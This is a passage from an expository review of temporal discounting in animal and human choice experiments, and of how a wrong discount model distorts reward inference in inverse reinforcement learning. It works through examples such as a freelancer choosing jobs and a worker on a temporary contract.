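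The other task imitated foraging in a patch of food that runs out. A monkey could stay and get a drink after 0.6 seconds, but each drink was smaller than the last. Or it could leave, wait between about 5 and 13 seconds without a drink, and start again with a full-sized one. Under foraging theory, it should leave once staying yields less reward per second than the average over the whole cycle. All four monkeys stayed longer when leaving took longer, and they left close to the best moment. Their discount rates from the first task predicted that they would stay much longer than they did. Those rates also varied from day to day without any matching change in when the monkeys left. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that Carter and Redish had similar results with rats, which came closer to maximising reward rate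 when foraging than in two-way choices.

One explanation is that the monkeys underestimated the wait after the drink. Suppose one option is 97 microlitres after 1 second and the other is 135 microlitres after 5 seconds, and each trial lasts 7 seconds including the wait before the next. The larger drink gives the higher reward rate because both trials take the same time. But if the monkey counts the time after a drink as half its real length, the trial seems to last 4 seconds with the small drink and 6 with the large one. The small drink then seems to give about 24 microlitres per second and the large one 22.5, so the monkey chooses the small one. It is trying to maximise reward rate and has no preference for early drinks, but it misjudges how long each trial lasts.

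An earlier experiment by Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden supports this. According to Namboodiri and colleagues, the experimenters made the wait equally long after either drink and varied it between 0 and 10 seconds. Its length clearly affected how steeply the monkeys seemed to discount, much as it should for an animal that maximises reward rate. But the monkeys always behaved as if the wait were shorter than it was. Kane and colleagues add that animals seem to discount less when experimenters signal how long this wait will last or mark its end with a small reward.

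Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that a faulty sense of time is the full explanation, because animals judge intervals of seconds quite accurately in other tasks. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests an answer to this objection. Keeping precise track of time takes effort, and an animal has more reason to make that effort before a reward, when its choice can still affect the outcome, than afterwards. An animal with a good sense of time could therefore still underestimate the waits it isn't paying attention to.

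### Rats that prefer their reward early

Kane and colleagues ran more thorough tests on two groups of eight rats, which foraged for sugar water by pressing a lever. The rats correctly stayed longer in richer patches, left sooner when a patch ran out faster, and stayed about two presses longer when the trip to the next patch took 30 seconds instead of 10. But they consistently stayed too long, by about three presses in that experiment. Most foraging studies find the same tendency in rodents, humans and other primates, so accept-or-reject decisions may be further from optimal than the monkeys' results suggest.

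The results of two tests are especially hard to explain with a theory based on reward rate. In one test, the researchers doubled every reward and every delay. This doesn't change the best time to leave, but the rats stayed about two presses longer. In the other, each press took 15 seconds in total, and the sugar water came either at once or after 3 seconds. The reward rate was identical, but the rats left the patch more than two presses sooner when the sugar water was delayed.

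A rat that underestimated the wait after a reward would also behave like this. To check, Kane and colleagues made that wait either 3 or 12 seconds. The rats correctly left earlier when it was 12. If they had been underestimating the wait, they should also have overstayed by more in the 12-second condition, because there was more time to overlook. The researchers found no significant difference in overstaying, although with eight rats they could have missed a small one.

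The rats in this last test then did a two-way choice task that comes close to separating the cost of time from a preference for early rewards. In one version, a longer delay before the larger reward made the whole trial longer. In the other, the researchers shortened the wait afterwards to keep the trial the same length. Each extra second of delay reduced the log odds of choosing the larger reward by 0.24 in the first version and by 0.15 in the second. So a little over a third of the rats' apparent impatience disappeared when the delay no longer lengthened the trial.

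Of the models the researchers tried, the best across all the tasks splits a reward's value into two parts, one that fades quickly with delay and one that fades slowly. This looks like a real preference for early rewards. For three of the eight rats, the model predicted choices between two options better when fitted to the rats' foraging than when fitted to those choices directly.

Kane and colleagues fitted each discounting model to the two-way choices twice, once counting only the next reward and once counting all the rewards that would follow. The models that counted only the next reward fitted worse and gave steeper estimates of discounting. So leaving out later rewards when inferring preferences from behaviour exaggerates discounting, even in animals that do discount.

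### Giving too little weight to the rest of life

Sutlief and colleagues looked for a single mistake that would explain why animals choose well when they accept or reject one offer but badly when they choose between two. They considered what would happen if an animal misjudged each quantity it needs to calculate its reward rate. Most errors either failed to produce impatience or made the accept-or-reject decisions worse too. The error that fitted both behaviours was giving too little weight to the time outside an option, while knowing the correct reward rate during that time. Giving too much weight to the time inside the option has the same effect. They call this explanation the Malapportionment Hypothesis.

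The freelancer from the previous section can make the same mistake. In the slack season, he should take the big jobs, which earn him £42.50 an hour overall, against £40 for quick ones. Suppose he underweights his other work by half, counting the hour between jobs as half an hour and the £20 it pays as £10. Quick jobs then seem to bring in £70 every hour and a half, or £46.67 an hour, and big jobs £160 every three and a half hours, or £45.71 an hour. So he takes the quick jobs and earns £2.50 an hour less than he would from big ones.

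He would still make the right decision about a single offer. A job improves his overall rate if it pays more per hour than his other work, however he divides his time between them. He knows his other work pays £20 an hour, so he accepts anything that pays more. This holds only if his mistake doesn't change what he thinks his other work pays per hour. If he remembered the hour as half an hour but still remembered earning £20 in it, he would think his other work paid £40 an hour, and he would turn down jobs paying £30 that he ought to accept.

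Sutlief and colleagues use this point against a model by Namboodiri and colleagues, in which an animal estimates its reward rate from a limited stretch of its recent past. That estimate can include recent rewards from the option on offer, which leads the animal to overestimate the reward rate outside that option. An animal that chose this way would be too impatient in both kinds of decision.

The hypothesis is neat, but it was built to match a known pattern, and the paper that proposed it reported no new data. It does make testable predictions. The magnitude and sign effects should be weaker than they would be for someone who maximises reward rate perfectly, and preference reversals should happen at longer delays.

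The rats' results don't settle the matter. Kane and colleagues tested three ways in which a rat might misjudge time, and their discounting model did better than all of them. A reviewer objected that three were too few to thoroughly refute such theories. Kane and colleagues did not test the Malapportionment Hypothesis, which came later. It is also about whether to start something, while most of the rats' decisions were about when to stop. But it doesn't obviously explain why the rats stayed longer when every reward and delay doubled.

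### From seconds to months

Almost all of this evidence concerns delays of less than a minute. IRL is more likely to be used to model how people save, study or look after their health, and it's far from clear that the results apply to those decisions.

The rates at which people appear to discount differ greatly between tasks. Seinstra and colleagues also gave their participants a standard questionnaire about hypothetical sums of money, with delays of 7 to 186 days. The median discount rate, k, was about 0.01 per day on the questionnaire, but 0.10 per second, or 8,640 per day, in the two-way task with real waiting. A single fixed preference for early money could not produce both values. The gap is less puzzling if k partly reflects the cost of waiting, because only the real waits kept people from doing anything else.

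If k measured a general trait such as patience, the people who were most impatient over seconds should also be the most impatient over months, even if their values of k differed. The correlation in Seinstra and colleagues' data was 0.21, just short of statistical significance. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021) also compared a task with real waiting to one with hypothetical delays and found no correlation. Anxiety was related to people's choices when they really had to wait but not when they only imagined waiting, which suggests that the two tasks draw on different mental processes. These results don't rule out a modest link, but they make it risky to use someone's patience in a ten-minute game to predict long-term choices such as pension saving.

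The human experiments also leave out much of what makes immediate rewards tempting. The Japanese men collected their yen at the end of the session, Seinstra's participants got a cheque, and Bixter and Luhmann's students earned points. Schweighofer and colleagues mention an experiment by Forzano and Logue in which people chose more impulsively when they drank juice after each choice than when they earned money or points to exchange for juice at the end. Someone could judge the value of time very well in a game and still be unable to resist food in front of them. The monkeys and rats drank their rewards immediately, which may partly explain why they seemed so much less patient than the people.

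## What happens when a planning horizon changes with the situation?

Most of the people and animals in the previous section made the same kind of choice repeatedly under steady conditions. In ordinary life, time runs out, people wait without being told how long, and they may know little about their alternatives. All of these can be good reasons to shorten the planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent considers consequences when it chooses. An observer who assumes that the horizon never changes will probably mistake a shorter one for impatience.

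### When time runs out

A worker on a temporary contract makes 10 units an hour. Two hours of training would raise that to 13, but the skill is useless once the contract ends. With 10 hours left, she could train and then make 13 units an hour for eight hours, which gives 104 units against 100 without training. With 8 hours left, she would have only six hours at the higher rate, which gives 78 units against 80. The break-even point is 8 hours and 40 minutes left, so she should accept the training in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though she cares as much about later units as earlier ones.

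Suppose an IRL system observes her refusing to train with 8 hours left, but assumes that her work goes on forever. If she discounts exponentially by a factor γ per hour, working without training is worth 10/(1−γ) and training first is worth 13γ²/(1−γ). She would refuse only if γ² were below 10/13, so the system infers that γ is below 0.877. Over 24 hours this compounds to about 0.04, so she would value a reward tomorrow at no more than about 4 percent of the same reward today.

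That discount factor would make sense if her contract had no fixed end but had a 12.3 percent chance of ending every hour, so that it lasted about eight hours on average. The deadline therefore does affect the learner's estimate, but the learner treats that effect as part of her preferences. If she later gets a permanent job, it will predict that she refuses training there too, even though she would recover what she gave up for the training within nine hours.

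If the learner had also seen her accept with 10 hours left, it would need a γ above 0.877 to explain that choice. It would then have to treat one of the two choices as a mistake, or infer that she became more impatient within two hours. But she never abandons a plan, because with 10 hours left she wouldn't plan to work for two hours and train afterwards, which would bring only 20 + 78 = 98 units.

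Deadlines also change how long a forager should stay in one place. In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025), 34 people collected coins from boxes in a video game, with either 25 or 50 seconds of foraging time per round. Opening another box in the same area took 3.4 seconds on average, while moving to a new area and opening a box there took 6.1 seconds. A player with five seconds left should therefore open another box nearby, even if it holds only one coin. Under the usual foraging rule, which is to leave an area once it yields less than the overall average, that player would be staying too long. Simonelli and colleagues point out that the rule assumes unlimited time. They worked out the best choices from a decision tree that covers only the time available.

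### Giving up on a wait

A commuter might wait 15 minutes for a bus and then take a taxi that was there from the beginning. The commuter has learned something about when the bus will come by waiting, so switching to the taxi need not be a failure to stick to a plan. If buses come at least every 20 minutes, one must be close, but if they sometimes break down, a long wait suggests that a much longer one may be ahead.

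In *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, McGuire and Kable (2011) tested whether people adjust to this difference. In a New Jersey shopping mall, 40 people each had ten minutes to earn money on a laptop. On each trial, they could wait an unknown time for 15 cents, or give up at any moment and take 1 cent. The next trial started two seconds after the last one ended.

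For half the participants, the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 seconds. The best strategy was to wait every time, which earned an average of 15 cents every 8 seconds, or $11.25 in total. Someone who had already waited 8 seconds was certain to get the money within 4 more seconds.

The other half faced a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which most delays are short but some are very long. Half the delays were under 3.6 seconds, but a quarter were between 15.9 and 90 seconds. A person who had waited 3.6 seconds without success therefore had an even chance of having to wait at least 12.3 seconds more. Giving up after roughly 2 seconds would have earned a person about $11.40, compared with about $6 for always waiting.

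The best moment to give up depends on the cost of time. At 2.13 seconds, the chance of the reward arriving has fallen to about 13.6 percent per second. The reward pays 14 cents more than giving up, so another second of waiting is worth about 1.9 cents. A person who always gives up at this point earns the same amount per second, so waiting any longer costs more than it brings in.

The participants adjusted in the right direction. McGuire and Kable measured how long people were willing to wait over the first 11 seconds of a delay, and found a median of 9.7 seconds in the first group and 3.3 in the heavy-tailed group. The heavy-tailed group also gave up sooner on trials where they had already waited at least a second, so they were not just refusing to wait in the first place. But they earned a median of only $7.29, compared with $10.69 in the other group. Several of them remained very patient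 when they should have given up.

These participants chose the larger reward, waited for it, and then settled for a smaller one that they could have had at the start. In a follow-up, *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012), McGuire and Kable explain that this reversal can be the best choice for someone who doesn't know how long a delay will last. The person's preferences stay the same, but their estimate of the remaining wait gets longer.

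### Reward rate or waiting times?

Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017), in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, used nearly the same task with 50 people who had fasted for four hours. Each person faced both distributions in alternating five-minute blocks, and a token's colour showed which one applied. In blocks without a drink, the 48 people in the analysis were about three times as likely to give up at any given moment when the delays were heavy-tailed, and they earned slightly more (1.62 cents per second compared with 1.52). Fung and colleagues conclude that a higher reward rate makes people less persistent because it raises the cost of waiting.

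The difference in reward rate seems much too small to explain such a large change. The best strategies would have earned 1.90 and 1.86 cents per second, a difference of 2 percent, but one involves giving up after 2.13 seconds and the other never giving up. More likely, people learned what a long wait implied about the time remaining. Fung and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest testing it with distributions that differ in shape but allow the same reward rate.

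McGuire and Kable's experiment was already close to that test. The best possible earnings were almost the same in their two groups, and the heavy-tailed group earned less per second. If people had responded only to their reward rate, that group should have been more patient.

Hunger also affected people's willingness to wait in Fung's experiment. Between some blocks, half the participants drank 75 millilitres of a sweet caloric drink, and the other half drank water. The caloric drink made people more likely to give up than in their own blocks without a drink, by 32 percent with the uniform delays and 14 percent with the heavy-tailed ones. This may have been a mistake with the uniform delays, where it was always best to wait. Fung and colleagues cite other studies in which glucose made people more patient, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that someone's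 willingness to wait can change within an hour for reasons that have little to do with what their time is worth.

The same reasoning may apply to well-known tests of self-control in children. McGuire and Kable note that in several of the most famous, the children didn't know how long they would have to wait. In *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, they argue more generally that people with stable preferences and accurate expectations may still stop waiting for a delayed reward.

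Children may also doubt that the reward will come at all. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds could earn a second marshmallow by waiting up to 15 minutes without eating the first. They waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition. Those who had first seen commitments fail waited an average of 535 seconds in one condition and 394 in another. An observer who didn't know what the children had seen would probably conclude that some had less willpower.

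### Staying too long in an unfamiliar place

Discounting the future can also make sense for someone who knows little about their surroundings. Predictions about the distant future usually depend more on an accurate picture of the world than predictions about the next few seconds do, so someone whose picture may be wrong can do better by giving distant consequences less weight.

In *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning*, Harhen and Bornstein (2022) used this idea to explain why foragers often stay too long in a patch that is running out. They had people mine imaginary planets for gems in five six-minute blocks, and analysed the choices of 116 of them. The first dig on each planet yielded about 100 gems. Each later dig yielded about 20, 50 or 80 percent as many as the one before, depending on the type of planet. Moving to a new planet took about 15 seconds,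 and the next planet was of the same type 80 percent of the time. Participants had to learn the planet types and how often the type changed for themselves.

In this kind of task, discounting makes people stay, because digging brings gems right away and travelling doesn't. Suppose a player could expect 20 gems from mining elsewhere in the time that one dig takes. If the last three digs brought 100, 50 and 25 gems, the next will bring about 12.5, so leaving is better. But if the player discounts the value of leaving by multiplying it by 0.6, that value falls to 12 and another dig seems slightly better.

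In Harhen and Bornstein's model, this discount becomes steeper when the player is less sure what type of planet they are on. The model therefore predicts that people will overstay less as they gain experience, and more after an unexpected change of planet type. Participants did overstay less in the last two blocks than in the first two. They also overstayed more after a change of type on the two poorer types of planet, where most of the overstaying happened, but across all planets this difference was just short of statistical significance. The model predicted leaving times better than two alternatives for 64 percent of participants. The journal version, *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning*, concludes that overstaying can result from rational learning together with a sensible response to uncertainty.

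The players may not have been discounting, though. The model multiplies the value of leaving by a number below 1, so a player who underestimated the value of the other planets by the same proportion would behave identically.

Some of the variation in how long people stay may be random. In *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) reanalysed data from two groups of people and one group of rats. They assumed that foragers know exactly what a patch yields but leave at random, with a probability that rises as the reward falls. This accounted for how much each forager's leaving times varied. An observer therefore shouldn't infer a change of horizon every time someone leaves earlier or later than before. But randomness alone wouldn't make people stay longer after a change of planet type, so it doesn't fully replace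 Harhen and Bornstein's explanation.

Some people also appear to overstay without a good reason. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* describes people who searched patches for too long even though the experimenters had warned them that trying to find every reward would hurt their performance. Their training results and answers to questions afterwards gave no sign that they had misunderstood the task.

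### How far back an animal looks

Namboodiri and colleagues propose that an animal's tolerance of delay depends on how much of its past it uses to estimate its reward rate. Their theory starts from the difficulty of planning ahead. An animal usually can't foresee its future choices, and even if it could foresee its next ten choices between two options, it would have to compare 1,024 sequences to be sure of finding the best one. It can instead use its recent past to estimate what its time is worth.

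Suppose an animal earned a total reward R over the last T seconds. An option with reward r and delay t would bring its average over the past and the option together to

(R + r) / (T + t)

In the theory, the animal picks the option that makes this average highest. If a is the past reward rate, R/T, then the immediate reward that would have the same effect is

v = (r − a·t) / (1 + t/T)

This has the same form as the freelancer's formula, with T in place of the outside time. T describes how the animal uses its memory, whereas the outside time was a feature of the freelancer's work that an observer could measure with a clock.

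Suppose an animal has been earning 0.5 units per second and can choose between 10 units after 2 seconds and 16 units after 8 seconds. If it averages over the past 10 seconds (T = 10), the small reward is worth 7.5 to it and the large one 6.7, so it takes the small one. If T is 60 seconds, they are worth 8.7 and 10.6, so it takes the large one. Its choice switches at T = 16 seconds. The animal seems more patient when T is longer, even though its past reward rate is the same.

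Using a long stretch of the past has drawbacks, because conditions may have changed since then and keeping track of a long history takes effort. An animal also can't survive indefinitely without food, however high its average intake over the long term. Namboodiri and colleagues give the example of choosing between 10 million units of food in 100 days and 10 units in a tenth of a day. The first option has a reward rate a thousand times higher, but the animal would starve before it got anything. They therefore expect the best T to depend on the environment.

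The theory may also explain why experiments on animals have often failed to find the magnitude effect, the seemingly shallower discounting of large rewards. An option's value as a share of its reward depends on a/r, so the effect appears when r grows and a stays the same. But in many animal experiments, the rewards in a session are all large or all small, so doubling them also doubles a. The ratio a/r then stays the same, and the effect disappears. People who answer a questionnaire about larger hypothetical sums have not been earning at a higher rate beforehand, so they should still show the effect.

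### Can an adjustable horizon explain anything?

A horizon that can change freely is hard to test, because it will fit almost any behaviour. If the animal above takes the 10 units, an observer can suppose that T was less than 16 seconds, and if it takes the 16 units, that T was more. If it keeps switching, the observer can suppose that T keeps changing. Namboodiri and colleagues suggest that differences in patience between individuals reflect values of T that suit their different environments. But choices between these two rewards can't show that this is wrong unless someone measures T or the environments separately. An IRL system that could pick a new horizon for every decision would have the same problem, because it could explain every choice without learning what the person wants.

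The best reply is that the horizon has to follow from features of the task that someone can measure without looking at the choices. The worker's deadline passes this test, because we can calculate from her output and the length of the training that she should start refusing it with 8 hours and 40 minutes left. McGuire and Kable's experiment passes too. They used only the delays to calculate the best time to give up, and their prediction could have failed. It partly did, because the heavy-tailed group changed its behavior in the right direction but earned far less than it could have.

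Harhen and Bornstein's model does less well by this standard. It predicts when people should discount more steeply, but not by how much, because the researchers fitted the strength of the discounting separately for each participant. They did check for overfitting by testing the model on planets left out of the fitting. *Structure learning as a mechanism of overharvesting* describes a harder test of a similar model, which implied that people's behaviour should depend on the order in which an environment becomes more or less changeable. An experiment confirmed this.

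A comparable test of Namboodiri and colleagues' theory would estimate T from how quickly an animal reacts when rewards become scarce, then use that estimate to predict how long the animal will wait for a larger reward. An animal that averages rewards over the past 10 seconds should react much sooner than one that averages them over the past minute, and should also be less willing to wait.

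## What happens to the inferred rewards when the discount function is assumed?

When designers fix a learner's discount factor in advance, the learner can explain a person's choices only through the rewards. If the choices depend on the cost of time, the resulting error ends up in the inferred rewards.

Suppose such a learner watches the freelancer in the busy season, when he chooses a one-hour job that pays £60 over a three-hour job that pays £150. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 per hour and treats each choice as a separate problem that ends when the client pays. If the quick job is worth q to him and the big job is worth b, he should take the quick job only if 0.99q is at least 0.99³b. The learner therefore infers that the quick job is worth at least 0.99², or about 98 percent, as much to him as the big one. The true figure is 40 percent, because he cares only about the money.

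If the learner is given the fees, it must infer that he dislikes the big job, as it did with the plumber. If the quick job is worth its £60, the big one can be worth at most £61.22, so his dislike must offset nearly £89 of its fee. This sounds plausible, since many people find long projects tedious, and nothing in the learner's data contradicts it.

The more consistent he is, the worse the estimate gets, because more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Boltzmann model. Suppose he takes the quick job 19 times out of 20, and α is 0.1 per pound. The log odds are 2.94, so under the model the quick job must be worth about £29 more to him than the big one. The big job is then worth only about £31 to him, roughly half as much as the quick one.

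### The same freelancer in the slack season

In the slack season, his other work pays £20 an hour instead of £40, and he switches to big jobs. The learner's model contains only the two jobs' rewards and delays, which haven't changed, so it predicts that he will keep taking quick jobs. A scheduling program that relied on this prediction would earn him £40 an hour when he could earn £42.50.

A learner that first observed him in the slack season would do better at first. It would see him take the big job and correctly infer that the quick one is worth at most 98 percent as much. But even with exactly the right rewards, it would wrongly predict that he takes big jobs in the busy season too. Designers who tested it only in the slack season would see no sign of the error.

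If the learner's data cover both seasons but not what his other work pays, they show him taking the quick job about half the time. Under the Boltzmann model, an even split means that both options have the same discounted value, so the learner now infers that the quick job's reward is exactly 98 percent of the big one's. It treats his well-judged response to the seasons as random error. This risk is common because methods that allow for human error usually assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points this out about several of them.

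### One job or a whole cycle?

The discount factor of 0.99 is not really the problem. Suppose the learner keeps it but models the freelancer's whole future, in which each job leads to an hour of other work and then to another choice. With quick jobs in the busy season, one cycle is worth 0.99 × 60 + 0.99² × 40, or £98.60. Each later cycle is worth 0.99² times the one before, so the total is 98.60/(1 − 0.99²), or about £4,955. The table uses each job's true pay to compare the two ways of valuing it.

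| Season and job | Value of one job alone | Value of all future cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, quick | £59.40 | £4,955 |
| Busy, big | £145.54 | £4,669 |
| Slack, quick | £59.40 | £3,970 |
| Slack, big | £145.54 | £4,181 |

The model of the whole future predicts his choice correctly in both seasons, as would any model with a discount factor above about 0.935 per hour. With a lower factor, the model would wrongly predict that he chooses quick jobs in the slack season.

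It also gets the rewards nearly right. If the learner is given the pay for his other work and the big job is assumed to be worth £150, his choice in the busy season implies that the quick job is worth at least £54, and his choice in the slack season implies that it is worth at most £64. The true value is £60. The first learner could only treat the change between seasons as noise, but here it narrows the estimate to a range of £10.

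The mistake is to treat each choice as an isolated episode, a run of events with a definite end. In that model, the big job's two extra hours reduce its value to him by only 2 percent. In reality, they also delay everything he would earn afterwards.

The mistake would do no harm if all episodes were the same length. Over four hours in the busy season, two quick jobs and two hours of other work bring in £200, while one big job and one hour of other work bring in £190. In the slack season, the figures are £160 and £170. Adding up the money gives the right answer in both seasons. The isolated learner goes wrong because it compares a one-hour episode with a three-hour one.

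### Different rewards, same behaviour

The freelancer is one case, but there are also general results on what a wrong discount factor can do. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) start from the fact that several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. By their definition, a behavioural model determines the reward up to a set of transformations when two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if a transformation in the set turns the first into the second. Even with unlimited data, a learner that uses the model cannot tell such reward functions apart.

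Under the Boltzmann model with exponential discounting, behavior determines the reward only up to two kinds of transformation. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The other, potential shaping, moves reward through time by adding reward when the agent reaches a state and subtracting it, adjusted for the delay, when the agent leaves.

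Here is a version of their example with numbers. A woman can walk straight home, which is worth 8 to her, or go through a park. The first part of the park route is worth 0 and the second part is worth 10, but she applies a discount factor of 0.9 to the second part. The park route is therefore worth 9, so she prefers it.

Now suppose that the first part were worth 180 to her and the second −190. The route would still be worth 180 − 0.9 × 190 = 9, and she would behave the same way. But the two reward functions can lead to different choices if the discount factor changes slightly. At 0.91, the original rewards make the park route worth 9.1, so she should take it, while the new ones make it worth 7.1, so she should walk straight home. Even a perfect model of her behavior might not show which answer is right.

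In this example, the learner has the right discount factor for the person but then uses the reward with a different one. Skalse and Abate also analyse learners that assume the wrong factor from the start. They call a model robust to an error if every reward function it infers from the person's actual behaviour is equivalent to the true one, for instance because both have the same optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state). The model must also be able to account for any behaviour the person might show, and the rewards it infers would have to be equivalent if it were correct.

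They prove that a behavioural model is not robust to a wrong discount factor, however small the error, if it can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. This applies to all three standard models. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, so the agent never has to choose between a sooner reward and a later one.

Even a small error in the discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the error in the reward with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much an agent could lose by pursuing one instead of the other. They prove that a model with a wrong discount factor cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two reward functions are almost unrelated. This is because people with opposite reward functions can behave identically. The learner cannot tell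 them apart, so its answer must be far from the truth for at least one of them.

### How worrying are these theorems?

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that large errors are common. Disguising the woman's mild preference for the park required rewards of 180 and −190, which are very unlikely. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem can disappear if the learner considers only some reward functions, such as those that reward a single step. This restriction helps only if the person's true reward function is among those considered.

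The freelancer's case shows that such restrictions aren't enough. The learner infers only two modest numbers, with no room for huge rewards that cancel out, but it still overstates the value of the quick job relative to the big one by a factor of more than two. The error arises because the behavioural model leaves out what the freelancer does after the job.

Misjudging how reliably people choose is much less serious than assuming the wrong discount factor, which changes rewards by different amounts depending on when they arrive. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if α is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why for a closely related model, in which a wrong noise level multiplies all the rewards by the same number. For example, if the person is half as reliable as the learner assumes,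 every inferred reward is half its true size. The paper also shows that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch does very little harm.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) sums up earlier work by Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. That is fair if "wrong" means differing at all from the true reward function. But many uses need only a reward function that gives the right ranking, and for those it matters which part of the behavioural model is wrong.

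### Discounting that is not exponential

Replacing the exponential curve with a hyperbolic one does not solve the problem. In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate first had to decide how a person deals with preferences that change over time. Their gym example illustrates three possibilities. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person expects to stick to it, so she buys the membership but goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy the membership.

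For all three, they ask whether someone who knows how a person discounts could work out from her behaviour what she would do with a different discount function. This matters for any system that tries to remove a bias, because it has to infer rewards from a hyperbolic discounter and then apply them without hyperbolic discounting.

One theorem covers any two discount functions that differ at some delay short enough to occur. If a person discounts according to one of them, there is an environment in which her behaviour doesn't determine how she would act if she discounted according to the other. Whatever her true reward function is, another reward function would produce the same behaviour under her own discount function but different behaviour under the other.

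That environment could be very unusual, so a second theorem covers nearly all environments. The person's actions need only affect the chance of reaching at least one later state. But the theorem assumes more about the discount functions, which must give different weights to a reward one step away. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives that reward a weight of 0.5, so the theorem applies to any switch from this curve to an exponential one with a factor other than 0.5.

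Both results assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, the total value of future rewards can be infinite for a hyperbolic discounter, because the weights 1/(1+kt) fall too slowly to have a finite sum.

Neither theorem covers the freelancer, because Skalse and Abate exclude agents that maximise average reward and assume that the learner has the right discount function. They leave the case of a wrong discount function to future work. The theorems do show that the learner would face serious ambiguity even if the person were a hyperbolic discounter and the learner knew the exact curve. If the person is not discounting at all, the learner also has the wrong model.

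### Can a nearly correct model be good enough?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they ask whether the inferred reward gets steadily more accurate as the model of the person improves.

Hong and colleagues first prove that if a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of their behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

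Their second result gives conditions under which the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They measure the model's error by how far its predicted action probabilities, given the true reward, are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

One condition is that a single reward function fits the behaviour best. The other is a mathematical property called strong log-concavity, which they illustrate with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla. They admit that even some simple navigation problems violate this condition.

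They also work out what a wrong discount factor does to the error in the model. The limit they derive is proportional to

|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ is the factor the learner assumes and γ₂ is the person's own. This is the same as the difference between 1/(1 − γ₁) and 1/(1 − γ₂), and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that someone with factor γ takes into account. Factors of 0.50 and 0.51 correspond to 2 and 2.04 steps, which is a tiny difference. Factors of 0.98 and 0.99 correspond to 50 and 100 steps, so the same gap of 0.01 allows an error more than 1,000 times as large. For someone who maximises reward rate, the person's factor in effect approaches 1, and the limit grows until it guarantees nothing.

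Hong and colleagues used simple grid worlds in which a simulated person could walk to a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Short-sighted people stopped at the nearer point more often. The learner assumed they weren't short-sighted. Its estimate of the goal's value got worse as its predictions of their behaviour got worse, but small prediction errors led to only small errors in the estimated value.

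The same pattern appeared in data from ten human players of a spacecraft landing game. The learner had to infer where each player was trying to land. The players often crashed too early because they misjudged gravity, and the learner's estimates improved as its model of the players became more realistic.

These results seem to conflict with those of Skalse and Abate because the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, which rules out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's theorems depend on. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between reward functions, because two that are numerically close can lead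 to very different behaviour.

Hong and colleagues' result is about small errors, so it doesn't help with the freelancer, because the learner's model of him is badly wrong. With α at 0.1 per pound and the true rewards, the isolated model predicts that he will take the quick job about once in every 5,500 choices in the busy season, but he takes it nearly every time. The model's discount factor of 0.99 is very close to 1, the right value for someone who doesn't discount, but the size of the error should be judged by comparing predicted and actual behaviour.

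### Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared different mistaken assumptions about how people choose. They simulated people with known rewards and known biases, including several kinds of short-sightedness, and had a learner infer the rewards. One set of tests used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions.

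The learner did very badly when it assumed that a biased person chooses well apart from random errors. Its estimates of the rewards could be worse than the ones it started with. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't consider rewards as many steps away as the larger one. The learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. It makes much the same mistake about the freelancer's quick job, although he isn't short-sighted.

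The learner often did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better even when it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, such as treating a person who ignored everything beyond a certain number of steps as having a low discount factor, or the reverse.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the learner has the right model. They simulated drivers who valued speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic similarly, so the learner could infer almost nothing about how much each one valued speed. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who valued speed most went off the road to overtake, which gave the learner about one bit of information.

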